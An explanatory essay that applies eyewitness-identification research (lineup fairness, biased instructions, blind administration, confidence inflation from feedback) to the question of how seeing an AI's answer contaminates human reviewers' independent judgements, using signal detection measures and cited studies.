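# Human Review of AI Outputs and the Lessons of Eyewitness Research

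## What does it mean for an AI's answer to contaminate a human judgement?

In human review of AI, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Moderators review posts that software has marked as abusive, border officers review passport matches, and caseworkers decide whether to approve computed welfare decisions. In many of these systems, the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming their own. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in policing for about half a century. An officer's hint, or a lineup in which one face stands out, can steer an eyewitness towards a particular person, and an approving remark afterwards can make the witness surer of the choice. This research offers concepts and measures for working out how much of an answer came from the person who gave it.

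Suppose a reviewer opens a short video advertisement for a suitcase. Next to the video, the screen shows "AI: defect found", with a note that one wheel is in the wrong place. The reviewer looks at the wheel, agrees, and confirms the defect. The file now contains two findings against the video, one from the software and one from a person. Whether they are two pieces of evidence depends on what the reviewer would have answered with the note hidden, which cannot be determined from the file.

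*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind at Anoki, whose software turns catalogue pages into 15-second ads. AI models list possible faults on the reviewer's screen under an "Auto-flagged" tag, and a thumbs-up copies a finding into the reviewer's own answer. On one set of 60 ads, the majority of reviewers who could see the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later went through the same ads with the findings hidden marked 26% on average. One of the two had also reviewed the ads with the findings visible two weeks earlier, and went from 57% to 19%.

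Some of that gap may come from reviewers accepting the AI's findings without properly checking them. They accepted 75% of its product flags in the main round, but fewer than half of such flags were correct on other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing any AI output. Real defects were probably more common in the main round, though. Unaided reviewers also miss things. When the AI's findings were hidden, the reviewer who worked both with and without them marked 25% of scenes over the first 20 ads but only 12% over the last 20, while the typical time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. Agarwaal and colleagues accept that, without a trustworthy answer key for the ads, they cannot tell how many of the extra marks are right or how much of the agreement is over-trust.

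### Two jobs for one reviewer

How much this matters depends on why the company employs a reviewer. If it wants the best decision that the person and the software can reach together, it doesn't matter which of them spotted the wheel. But if it wants an independent check on the software, the reviewer's "yes" is useful only if the reviewer would have said "no" to a false flag. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between an operator who uses face recognition as a decision aid and one who oversees it.

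*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best way to combine human and AI judgements. People and an AI model checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. When people judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence, combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had collected, but not its verdict.

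The gain was possible because people and the AI made different errors. On the 280 hard sentences, the AI scored 60.5% and the unaided human majority scored 71.3%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that such a gain generally requires the errors to differ and someone to have a way to exploit the difference. So even the best combined decision needs the human to judge somewhat independently of the AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of including a person.

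Seeing an AI's answer can severely weaken a person's judgement as an independent check on it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to sort quotations from community discussions into themes, and showed some of them labels suggested by GPT-4 or another model. In the main experiment, people who saw suggestions accepted most of them and felt more confident in their work. The researchers then used the human labels as an answer key to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels) was 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

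GPT-4's answers were identical in both comparisons. The suggestions may have taught some annotators to label better, and the task is too subjective to rule this out. But the assisted answer key is close to worthless as a test of GPT-4, because GPT-4's own labels went into it.

Lawmakers mostly want human review to be an independent check, and they tend to assume it will be. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that give people a role in overseeing public-sector algorithms, typically as quality control. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot do this work reliably, so the requirement creates a false sense of security.

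### Telling the terms apart

A suggestion is any cue, such as an AI's answer, score or flag, that points a person towards one response before they have judged for themselves. The note about the wheel is a suggestion whether or not the wheel is wrong.

A judgement is contaminated when a person presents it as their own assessment of the evidence but a suggestion partly produced it. An independent judgement is one the person makes and records before learning what the AI or another reviewer concluded. A contaminated judgement can still be correct, as when a reviewer confirms a real defect because of the software's note. Relying on advice does not contaminate a judgement if the reviewer is open about it, for example by writing "accepted on the software's word", because readers then know where the answer came from.

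Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking of the evidence, as when a reviewer confirms the defect without opening the catalogue photo. Article 14(4)(b) of the European Union's AI Act names this bias and describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the wording simplifies decades of research. Confirmation bias is broader. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, describes it as favouring information that fits what one already believes, whatever the source of the belief. Contamination can also happen without automation bias, as when a reviewer compares the wheel with the photo for ten minutes, finds the comparison inconclusive, and follows the note.

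Anchoring occurs when a starting value pulls a later estimate towards it. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic 1974 experiment. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People guessed 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65. Similarly, an AI's severity score of 80 could lead a reviewer to give a score of 60 when they would otherwise have given 40.

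Confidence calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A reviewer who feels 80% sure about each of a hundred scenes, and is right about roughly eighty of them, is well calibrated. Confidence inflation worsens calibration because people become more certain without becoming more accurate. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes the case of Uriah Courtney, who was sentenced to life in prison for a sexual assault. When the victim first saw his photograph, she called it only "most similar" and put her confidence at 60%, but at the trial she was sure. DNA evidence cleared Courtney after he had served eight years.

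### The lineup and the four outcomes

In a lineup, the police show a witness several people, or more often their photographs, and ask whether the culprit, the person who committed the crime, is among them. The suspect is the person the police think may be guilty. Lineups are difficult mainly because the suspect may not be the culprit. The others in the lineup are fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. American photo arrays normally have one suspect and five fillers. If the suspect is innocent, the culprit is missing from the lineup. Researchers call this a target-absent lineup, and the right answer is to pick nobody.

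Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, explain why fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent, protect people. When a witness picks a filler, the police know it is an error and no one is jailed because of it. But when a witness picks an innocent suspect, the police can't tell the error from a correct identification. Most AI review has no fillers, so a reviewer who confirms a false flag leaves the same record as one who confirms a true flag.

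Without its fillers, the task becomes a yes/no judgement with four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer says "defect" | Reviewer says "no defect" |
|---|---|---|
| The scene has a defect | Hit | Miss |
| The scene is clean | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of defective scenes that get a "defect" answer, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean scenes that get one. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the hit rate alone is ambiguous. It can go up because a person tells the two kinds of scene apart better, or because the person has become readier to say "defect" to anything. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, separates these with two numbers, given here in the form that *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses:

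d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values, so researchers apply a small correction. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells true cases from false ones, regardless of how readily they say yes in general. A d′ of zero means they cannot tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person requires before saying yes, with positive values indicating reluctance and negative values readiness.

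In this invented example, an AI flag changes a reviewer's criterion (c) but not their sensitivity (d′). Working alone, the reviewer says "defect" to 69% of defective scenes and 31% of clean ones. The z-values are about 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1 and c is 0. With an AI flag beside the scene, the same reviewer says "defect" to 84% of defective scenes and 50% of clean ones. The z-values are then about 1 and 0, so d′ is still 1 but c has dropped to −0.5. The reviewer catches more defects because they require less evidence, but they are no better at telling defective scenes from clean ones.

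Give this reviewer an AI that is right on 85% of scenes of either kind, and suppose that a "no defect" message raises the criterion as much as a flag lowers it. If the AI's mistakes have nothing to do with which scenes the reviewer finds hard, the reviewer's accuracy climbs from 69% to about 79%, because most of the pushes go in the right direction. On the scenes that the AI gets wrong, however, the reviewer working alone would have contradicted it 69% of the time, and with the message on screen does so only 50% of the time. The same shift has improved the combined decision and weakened the check. (It has also left the pair behind the AI alone, at 85%.)

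Real people can behave much like this. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs carried a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from an earlier decision. The labels did not change sensitivity, but they shifted the criterion by one step on a seven-point certainty scale.

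### Is it a bias to follow good advice?

A serious objection to calling this contamination is that a sensible person follows a source that is usually right. Collins raises it against a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. They then reversed eight of the model's predictions in the test, so that it was right only 58% of the time. People with less time followed the reversed predictions more often, which the experimenters called anchoring bias. Collins replies that these participants had every reason to think the model's predictions were informative, whereas the wheel of fortune in the classic anchoring experiment carried no information about Africa, the subject of the question.

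The arithmetic supports Collins's view. If defects and clean scenes are equally common and an AI is right 85% of the time on both, a defect is nearly six times as likely as not when the AI flags one. Given that flag, a reviewer whose own look at the wheel favours "fine" by two to one should still confirm the defect.

People also often give an AI's answer too little weight. Mueller and colleagues told participants that a face recognition system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, and it then made no mistakes on the faces they saw. No participant matched its accuracy, since that would have meant deferring to it every time. Forensic scientists face a similar problem when potentially biasing information would make their conclusions more accurate. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) discusses what an examiner should do with such information, and notes that statisticians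 often prefer a biased estimator for its precision.

Much of this objection is right. "Bias" is a poor word if it implies that the reviewer has been foolish, and a reviewer who ignored a good AI on principle would do a worse job. But the objection only defends the reviewer's reasoning, and the problem is that the reviewer's answer becomes less useful to the people who rely on it.

People may follow advice about equally whether it is right or wrong. Howard and colleagues labelled each pair of faces "same person" for half of the labelled group and "different people" for the other half. The labels therefore held no information, but the volunteers didn't know this. The labels influenced their answers without improving them. Collins notices something similar in the student experiment, where whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct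 ones.

That trade-off is not inevitable. On the hard sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right, and significantly worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. The benefit had disappeared by a later round, when the raters were more practised, so it is probably too early to recommend this approach, but the result does show that an AI can help raters without giving them an answer.

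The other difficulty lies in how judgements are reported, and better reasoning doesn't fix it. Reason's *Rational Bias in Forensics* quotes work by Glen Whitman and Roger Koppl, who argue that examiners' conclusions depend partly on their prior beliefs about the suspect's guilt. A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed might let the confession tip a doubtful comparison into a match. That may be good reasoning about who committed the crime, but a jury that hears of both the confession and the match then counts the confession twice. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* therefore holds that examiners should rely only on information relevant to their task. Similarly, if a reviewer sensibly defers to the AI but records the result as an independent confirmation, the AI's answer is counted twice.

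### Why compare reviewers with witnesses?

The National Academies guide treats eyewitness identification as a form of object recognition, in which a person decides whether something in view is the same as something seen before. The suitcase reviewer makes the same kind of decision about a video and a catalogue photo. The witness and the reviewer both decide after someone else has indicated an answer, and the evidence may not settle the matter. In a showup, for example, the police present one person to the witness, who may infer that the police think this is the culprit. The note beside the video indicates an answer more openly.

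A reviewer can usually look at the evidence again, while a witness has to compare a face with a memory that fades and is easily altered. This may help the reviewer resist an AI's answer, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. In the study by Howard and colleagues, volunteers had both faces in front of them and as much time as they liked, and the labels still shifted their answers. They said they trusted computers more than people to identify a face, yet a label moved them about as far whether they believed it came from a computer or from a person.

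## How do lineups lead witnesses to the wrong person?

Eyewitness errors can come from the circumstances of the crime or from the way the police test the witness. In 1978 the American psychologist Gary Wells named these two kinds of causes estimator variables and system variables. The Association for Psychological Science lists distance, lighting, the witness's stress and the races of the culprit and witness among the estimator variables. Nobody can change these afterwards, so a court can only estimate how much they reduced the witness's accuracy. System variables are those investigators control, such as the choice of fillers, the instructions to the witness and whether the officer running the lineup knows who the suspect is.

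Anyone designing a procedure needs to focus on the system variables, because police can rewrite their instructions but can't change the lighting at a past robbery. For the suitcase reviewer, a blurred image of the wheel is like an estimator variable, and the note reading "AI: defect found" is like a system variable.

Wells compares a lineup to an experiment. The officer hypothesizes that the suspect is the culprit, and the witness's choice is the data. In a 2017 address, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, Wells said that everything that can go wrong with an experiment can go wrong with a lineup.

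### Picking the closest match

In a relative judgement, the witness picks whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit. This works if the culprit is there, but if he isn't, the witness picks the innocent person who looks most like him.

Wells and his colleagues tested this by removing the culprit from the lineup. They staged a crime 200 times, each time for a different witness, and warned every witness that the culprit might not be in the lineup. When 100 of the witnesses viewed a lineup that included him, 54% picked him, 25% picked an innocent person and 21% picked nobody. For the other 100, the researchers removed him without replacing him. If witnesses chose only when a face matched their memory, the 54% who would have picked him should have picked nobody, raising refusals from 21% to about 75%. Refusals rose only to 32%, and the remaining 68% picked someone innocent.

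The experiment doesn't prove that witnesses only compare the faces with one another, because a witness who checks each face against memory but accepts a weak match would also move on to the next-best face. Either way, the police may learn from a choice only that the witness found this face the best match in the lineup.

### A suspect who stands out

The witnesses in Uriah Courtney's case described the attacker as a white man in his mid-twenties with brown hair and a goatee. According to the National Academies guide, only two of the five fillers in the photo array had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. Someone who had read the description but never seen the attacker could have picked Courtney out.

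Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, measured how unfair lineups affect witnesses. Their 8,925 participants watched one of four 30-second videos of a crime, in which the culprit had a distinctive facial feature. After eight minutes of other tasks, they saw six photographs and could pick one or answer "Not Present". In the fair lineups, the researchers gave every face a similar feature, pixelated that part of every face, or covered it with a black rectangle. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the feature.

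| | Fair lineups | Suspect stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: witness picks him | 28–31% | 57% |
| Culprit absent: witness picks the innocent suspect | about 9% | 36% |
| Culprit absent: witness picks a filler | 44–46% | 22% |
| Culprit absent: witness picks nobody | 45–47% | 43% |

The fair lineups without the culprit had no designated innocent suspect, so the researchers estimated the 9% by dividing all the wrong picks by six. Still, when the culprit was absent, about as many people as before picked nobody, but many of those who would have picked a filler picked the innocent suspect instead.

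Witnesses picked the culprit nearly twice as often from the unfair lineups, but they also became worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. If a pick of the suspect counts as a "yes", sensitivity (d′) is about 0.8 for the fair lineups and 0.5 for the unfair ones, while the criterion (c) falls from about 0.9 to 0.1. These figures are rough because a lineup has more than two possible answers. Colloff and colleagues compared the lineups at equal false-alarm rates using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot correct picks against false ones at each level of confidence. The area under the curve, over the range they compared, was 0.008 for the unfair lineups and 0.015 to 0.016 for the fair ones.

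They explain the loss with the diagnostic-feature-detection model. A witness can weigh many features of a face, but only those that differ between the culprit and an innocent suspect help. In 1986, a woman who had described an attacker with a full beard and an afro picked Leonard Callace from a lineup. Callace had a full beard but straight hair, and the five fillers had only moustaches. The beard made Callace stand out from the fillers but couldn't distinguish him from the real attacker. His hair could, but the witness apparently gave it too little weight. He spent six years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. If all six men had worn full beards, the witness would have had more reason to consider other features.

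A conspicuous suspect affects sensitivity as well as the criterion, whereas the labels in the study by Howard and colleagues shifted only the criterion. This is probably because witnesses rely more on the distinctive feature and less on the useful ones. Witnesses also didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse, since picks from the unfair lineups were less accurate at every level of confidence.

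### What the officer says beforehand

An officer can imply that the culprit is in the lineup without pointing to anyone. In an example from the National Academies guide, the police tell a carjacking victim that they have caught someone in the stolen car, then ask the victim to view a lineup. The victim now expects to see the culprit, and may accept a weaker match than they otherwise would or even come to see an innocent person's face as the culprit's.

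Researchers call lineup instructions biased if they suggest that the culprit is present, and unbiased if they say that he may or may not be. In 1997 Nancy Steblay pooled the experiments that compared biased and unbiased instructions. Biased instructions made witnesses much less accurate when the culprit was absent, but had an average effect near zero when he was present. Those results indicate that warning witnesses he might be absent protects innocent suspects without making witnesses less accurate when he is present.

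Clark (2005), in *A Re-examination of the Effects of Biased Lineup Instructions in Eyewitness Identification*, disputed the second result. A lower criterion should lead witnesses to pick both more culprits and more innocent people, so an effect on only one of these would be strange. Clark re-examined the same experiments and found that correct identifications do increase under biased instructions. A neutral warning therefore also keeps some witnesses from picking the culprit. The warning is not enough by itself, either. Every witness in the culprit-removed experiment had heard one, and two-thirds of those who saw the lineup without the culprit still picked somebody.

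### What the officer knows

In a single-blind lineup, the administrator (the officer who runs it) knows which person is the suspect, but the witness does not. In a double-blind lineup, neither knows. An administrator who knows can reveal who the suspect is without meaning to. Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, a summary of a 2017 review by Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, describes how. When the witness lingers on a filler, the officer says to be sure to look at all the photographs. When the witness lingers on the suspect, the officer says to take their time, leans forward, or smiles.

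Greathouse and Kovera (2008), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, ran lineups with 234 pairs of witnesses and administrators. They varied whether the administrator knew which person was the suspect, whether the instructions were biased, whether the witness saw the photographs together or one at a time, and whether the culprit was in the lineup. Administrators who knew which person was the suspect behaved in ways more likely to bias the witness. Their knowledge increased identifications of the suspect most when the instructions were biased and the photographs were shown together.

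Picks of the suspect were also twice as diagnostic in the double-blind lineups. Diagnosticity here is the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they pick innocent ones. It can be misleading because it can rise when witnesses simply become more cautious. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0 says yes to 69% of true cases and 31% of false ones, a ratio of 2.2. If the same person's criterion rises to 1, the rates fall to 31% and 7%, and the ratio roughly doubles to 4.6, even though the person is no better at telling the cases apart.

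More tellingly, witnesses given biased instructions picked fewer fillers when the administrator knew who the suspect was. Kovera and Evelo conclude from the wider research that such administrators do harm mainly by leading witnesses who would have picked a filler to pick the suspect instead. An error that the police would have recognised then becomes evidence against the suspect.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Kovera and Evelo acknowledge that it varies considerably between studies, with some finding it when witnesses see the faces together and others when they see them one at a time. They also call double-blind testing the least studied of the lineup reforms. Zimmerman, Chorn and colleagues (2017), in *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, found that the administrator's knowledge of who the suspect was mattered when the lineup followed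 a long delay and showed the photographs together. It seems reasonable that hints influence witnesses most when their memories are weakest, though research hasn't settled the conditions under which the effect occurs.

Telling witnesses that the administrator doesn't know who the suspect is can't replace keeping the administrator from knowing. In *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence*, an experiment with 238 witnesses, everyone understood that the administrator didn't know. Remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2" still affected whom they picked and how confident they were. Double-blind testing works because the administrator has no knowledge to pass on, but remarks can still influence witnesses.

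An administrator's knowledge of who the suspect is can also affect the written record. According to Kovera and Evelo, officers who know may report the same witness behaviour differently from officers who don't. The record of a witness's judgement may therefore be distorted even if the witness ignores every hint.

In England and Wales, a computer presents video lineups, with a specially trained officer who doesn't know the suspect. Lindsay and Mah (2021), in *Eyewitness identification can be studied in social contexts online with large samples*, see merit in automating lineups because a computer can follow the same script for every witness. They suspect that small police forces struggle to find an officer who doesn't already recognise the suspect, and that some experienced officers resist because they believe they can help witnesses choose correctly.

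### A face seen before

Witnesses sometimes see the suspect's photograph before the lineup. Police without a suspect may show books of mugshots, and officers sometimes show a single photograph to check a name. Witnesses also search social media themselves. When the face appears again in the lineup, it looks familiar, and the witness may not remember why.

Psychologists call this a source memory failure, in which a person remembers information but forgets where it came from. The face is familiar from the photograph, but the witness thinks it is familiar from the crime. The witness might notice and discount an officer's hint, but is less likely to question a suggestion that feels like memory.

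*Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures* gives some idea of how much seeing the faces before a lineup might reduce accuracy. In one experiment, witnesses who went straight to the lineups made accurate decisions 63% of the time. In three others, witnesses first took a reaction-time test that showed them the lineup faces, and accuracy was around 40%. "Don't know" answers rose from 13% to between 33% and 36%. But a further experiment that also began with the test produced 66% accuracy, perhaps because its film was simpler and gave a better view. The drop is weak evidence about mugshots because the researchers were testing the reaction-time method and never randomly assigned people to see the faces beforehand. Witnesses had also seen the lineup faces in general, whereas the greater danger in a police case is that only the suspect's face is familiar.

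A lineup exposes the witness to the suspect's face. If a hesitant witness then views a second lineup containing the same suspect, that suspect may be the only person who appeared in both. The National Academies guide cites research showing that testing a memory can alter it and make later identifications less accurate, which is an argument for testing a witness on each suspect only once.

### How often do real witnesses pick a filler?

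Until the mid-1990s, the legal system largely ignored these experiments. Wells recalls officials replying that real witnesses would be too cautious to make the mistakes volunteers made. Researchers have since used police records to test this claim directly, because any witness who picks a filler has made a mistake. Across 11 field studies covering 6,734 real lineups, about 41% of witnesses picked the suspect, 35% picked nobody and 24% picked a filler. Of those who picked anyone, 37% picked a person the police knew to be innocent.

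*Recommendations for eyewitness identification evidence* (2020), a summary of a review by Wells and five other researchers, gives the exact rate as 23.7%, compared with 27.9% in laboratory studies. The figures are close enough to show that guessing is not rare among witnesses to real crimes.

With generous assumptions, the filler rate gives an upper limit on how many of the identified suspects were innocent, but not the actual number. Fillers were picked by 24% of witnesses, or about 5% for each filler if every lineup had five. If witnesses also picked an innocent suspect no more often than the average filler, then at most about 5% of them picked an innocent suspect, which would be about 12% of all suspect identifications. In the unfair lineups that Colloff and colleagues built, however, witnesses picked an innocent suspect more often than all five fillers combined, so for lineups like those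 the limit would be far too low.

A low filler rate can therefore be a bad sign. Making the suspect conspicuous halved filler picks in target-absent lineups, and an administrator who knew who the suspect was could also reduce them. A police force that became careless about both would record fewer errors even though its witnesses identified more innocent people.

### The 2020 recommendations

The American Psychology-Law Society published the review by Wells and his five co-authors in 2020, as an update of its earlier guidance, Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads*. It makes nine recommendations, four of which carry over from 1998:

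- choose fillers who keep the suspect from standing out
- tell the witness that the culprit may not be present
- use an administrator who doesn't know which person is the suspect
- record the witness's confidence when they choose

The other five are new:

- interview the witness before the lineup
- have evidence against the suspect before holding one
- record the whole procedure on video
- avoid repeating the test with the same witness and suspect
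- avoid showups where possible, and run them better where they are necessary

Before putting someone in a lineup, the police should have "evidence-based grounds to suspect" that person of the specific crime, and should write those grounds down. American law doesn't prevent them from acting on a hunch, and the National Academies guide cites a survey in which a significant fraction of agencies believed they needed little more than a hunch, or no evidence at all.

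The rule matters because an identification is less reliable when fewer of the suspects the police test are guilty. Suppose witnesses viewing a fair lineup pick a guilty suspect 29% of the time and an innocent one 9% of the time, roughly the rates in the experiment by Colloff and colleagues. If half of the suspects tested are guilty, about 76% of those identified will be guilty. If only one in ten is guilty, that share falls to 26%, although the witnesses are no worse and the lineup is just as fair.

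It is hard to know what share of real police lineups contain the culprit. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects* describes an attempt to estimate this share with a signal detection model, using how often witnesses picked suspects and fillers and how confident they were. On laboratory data, the model correctly estimated that half of the lineups contained the culprit. For lineups from the Houston police, it estimated 35%. At that rate, about 63% of identifications in the example above would be correct. The Houston estimate depends on real witnesses behaving as the model assumes, but it suggests that police suspicion alone is a poor guide to guilt.

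### Together or one at a time?

None of the nine recommendations specifies whether police should show the faces together (a simultaneous lineup) or one at a time (a sequential lineup). Many reformers once favored sequential lineups because a witness who sees one face at a time can't easily compare it with the rest, and so has to compare it with memory. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, reported that double-blind sequential lineups had made identifications twice as reliable as traditional lineups in the laboratory. It also described a field test, first reported in *A Test of the Simultaneous vs. Sequential Lineup Methods* by Wells, Steblay and Dysart, in which sequential lineups significantly reduced picks of fillers without significantly reducing "accurate positive identifications".

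But nobody knew for certain which identifications in the field were accurate. Sequential lineups may also just make witnesses less willing to pick anyone, so a drop in filler picks doesn't show that witnesses are better at recognizing the culprit.

The diagnostic-feature-detection model predicts instead that simultaneous lineups work better, because seeing all the faces at once lets a witness notice what they have in common, such as a beard, and discount it. Lindsay and Mah conclude that it is no longer clear that sequential lineups improve people's ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. They also point out that researchers need 214 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of false identifications from 10% to 20%, and that some of the published studies were fairly small.

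Police practice still follows the older view that sequential lineups are better. In a survey published by the National Institute of Justice, 61% of American agencies used sequential photo arrays, 24% used simultaneous ones and 13% allowed either. According to the same report, recent studies have found no clear advantage for sequential arrays and, in some cases, a modest one for simultaneous arrays. This evidence doesn't justify requiring police to use either method.

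### Better witnesses or more cautious ones?

The dispute extends to the reforms as a whole. In *Eyewitness Identification and the Accuracy of the Criminal Justice System*, Clark, Benjamin and colleagues argue that reformers have confused improving witnesses' ability to tell culprits from innocent suspects with deciding how many missed culprits society should accept to spare an innocent suspect. A reform that only makes witnesses more cautious reduces false identifications but misses more culprits, and psychologists have no special authority to decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable.

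*Eyewitness Identification Reforms* presents the reformers' answer, which is that picking the culprit because the procedure was suggestive shouldn't count as a correct identification lost to reform. A witness who follows the police's hint adds no new evidence, even when the hint is right, and the jury counts the police's suspicion twice, as with the confession in the fingerprint example.

This is convincing for administrators' cues, which supply the answer from outside the witness's memory, but much less so for sequential lineups. A witness who would have picked the culprit from six faces shown together, but hesitates when they appear one at a time, may have been relying on a real memory. Instructions fall somewhere in between, because telling a witness that the culprit is present encourages guessing but doesn't indicate which face to pick. Fair fillers are the easiest reform to defend, since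 Colloff and colleagues found that they improved sensitivity itself.

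## Why do witnesses become surer, and when does confidence show accuracy?

A fair lineup run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect protects the witness's choice from outside influence, but other people can still change how sure the witness later feels. In 1985, Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim, testified confidently that Ronald Cotton was her attacker. When she first picked out his photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". The police then gave her confirming feedback, and her confidence grew. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

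Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, point out that Thompson also later remembered the first identification differently. In a 2000 newspaper article, she wrote of it, "I was completely confident." She seems to have honestly forgotten her doubt.

### "Good, you identified the suspect"

Post-identification feedback is anything a witness learns after a choice that implies the choice was right or wrong. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield measured its effects in 1998. Their 352 participants watched a security video of a gunman and tried to pick him out from a set of photographs. His photograph wasn't included, so everyone picked an innocent person. The researchers told some witnesses "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was a different person in the set, and told the rest nothing. They then asked the witnesses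 how certain they had been when they chose, how good their view had been and how closely they had paid attention.

*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) reports that witnesses who heard the approving remark remembered being more certain than witnesses who heard nothing, while those who learned they had picked the wrong person remembered being less certain. Witnesses who heard the approving remark also reported a better view, closer attention and an easier decision. The remark could not have changed any of these, because it came after the video and the choice.

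*The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) pooled experiments with 7,000 participants from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia. The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* lists the effect sizes. Each effect size, d, is the difference in standard deviations between the average answers of witnesses who received confirming feedback and those who did not. It is a different measure from d′, which measures sensitivity. The last column converts d into a percentage, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

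| What the witness reported | d | Witnesses without feedback who score below the average witness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty when choosing | 0.98 | 84% |
| Willingness to testify | 0.98 | 84% |
| Having a good basis for the choice | 0.90 | 82% |
| Ease of the choice | 0.86 | 81% |
| Quality of the view | 0.58 | 72% |
| Attention paid | 0.48 | 68% |

American judges rely on some of these same reports. Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, *Manson v. Brathwaite*, a judge deciding whether to trust an identification considers the witness's certainty, view and attention, among other things. Feedback inflates what witnesses report about all three, so an officer's approving remark can help a mistaken witness pass a test meant to screen out mistaken identifications.

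According to Wixted and Wells, feedback raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, which makes confidence a poorer guide to who is right. Douglass and Steblay (2006), in *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, found that telling witnesses they were wrong, compared with telling them nothing, had a smaller effect than telling them they were right.

Feedback also affects witnesses to real crimes. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* describes a study of 134 such witnesses in the United Kingdom, who answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. Before they learned the result, witnesses who had picked the suspect already answered several of the questions differently from those who had picked a filler. These earlier answers are the useful ones, because later answers also reflect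 what the witness was told.

### Why witnesses forget their doubts

Wells and Bradfield argue that witnesses become surer because they have only a weak memory of how sure they were. People rarely note how certain they are while choosing a face, or how well they can see during a crime. When asked later, they work out an answer from what they now know. A witness told that they picked the right man concludes that they must have seen him well. A reviewer who learns that an AI agreed with them could reason in the same way.

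If this is right, witnesses who have already thought about their certainty should be harder to influence. Wells and Bradfield (1999), in *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections*, tested this with 156 people who had made false identifications. Before giving feedback, the researchers asked some of these witnesses to think privately for three minutes about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. This largely erased the effect of the feedback.

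Asking witnesses how confident they are before they hear feedback protects them only partly. In the second of the 1998 experiments, feedback had less influence on witnesses who had already reported their certainty than on the others, but it still had large effects on some of their answers. The main benefit of asking early is therefore the written answer, which stays the same even if the witness's memory of it changes.

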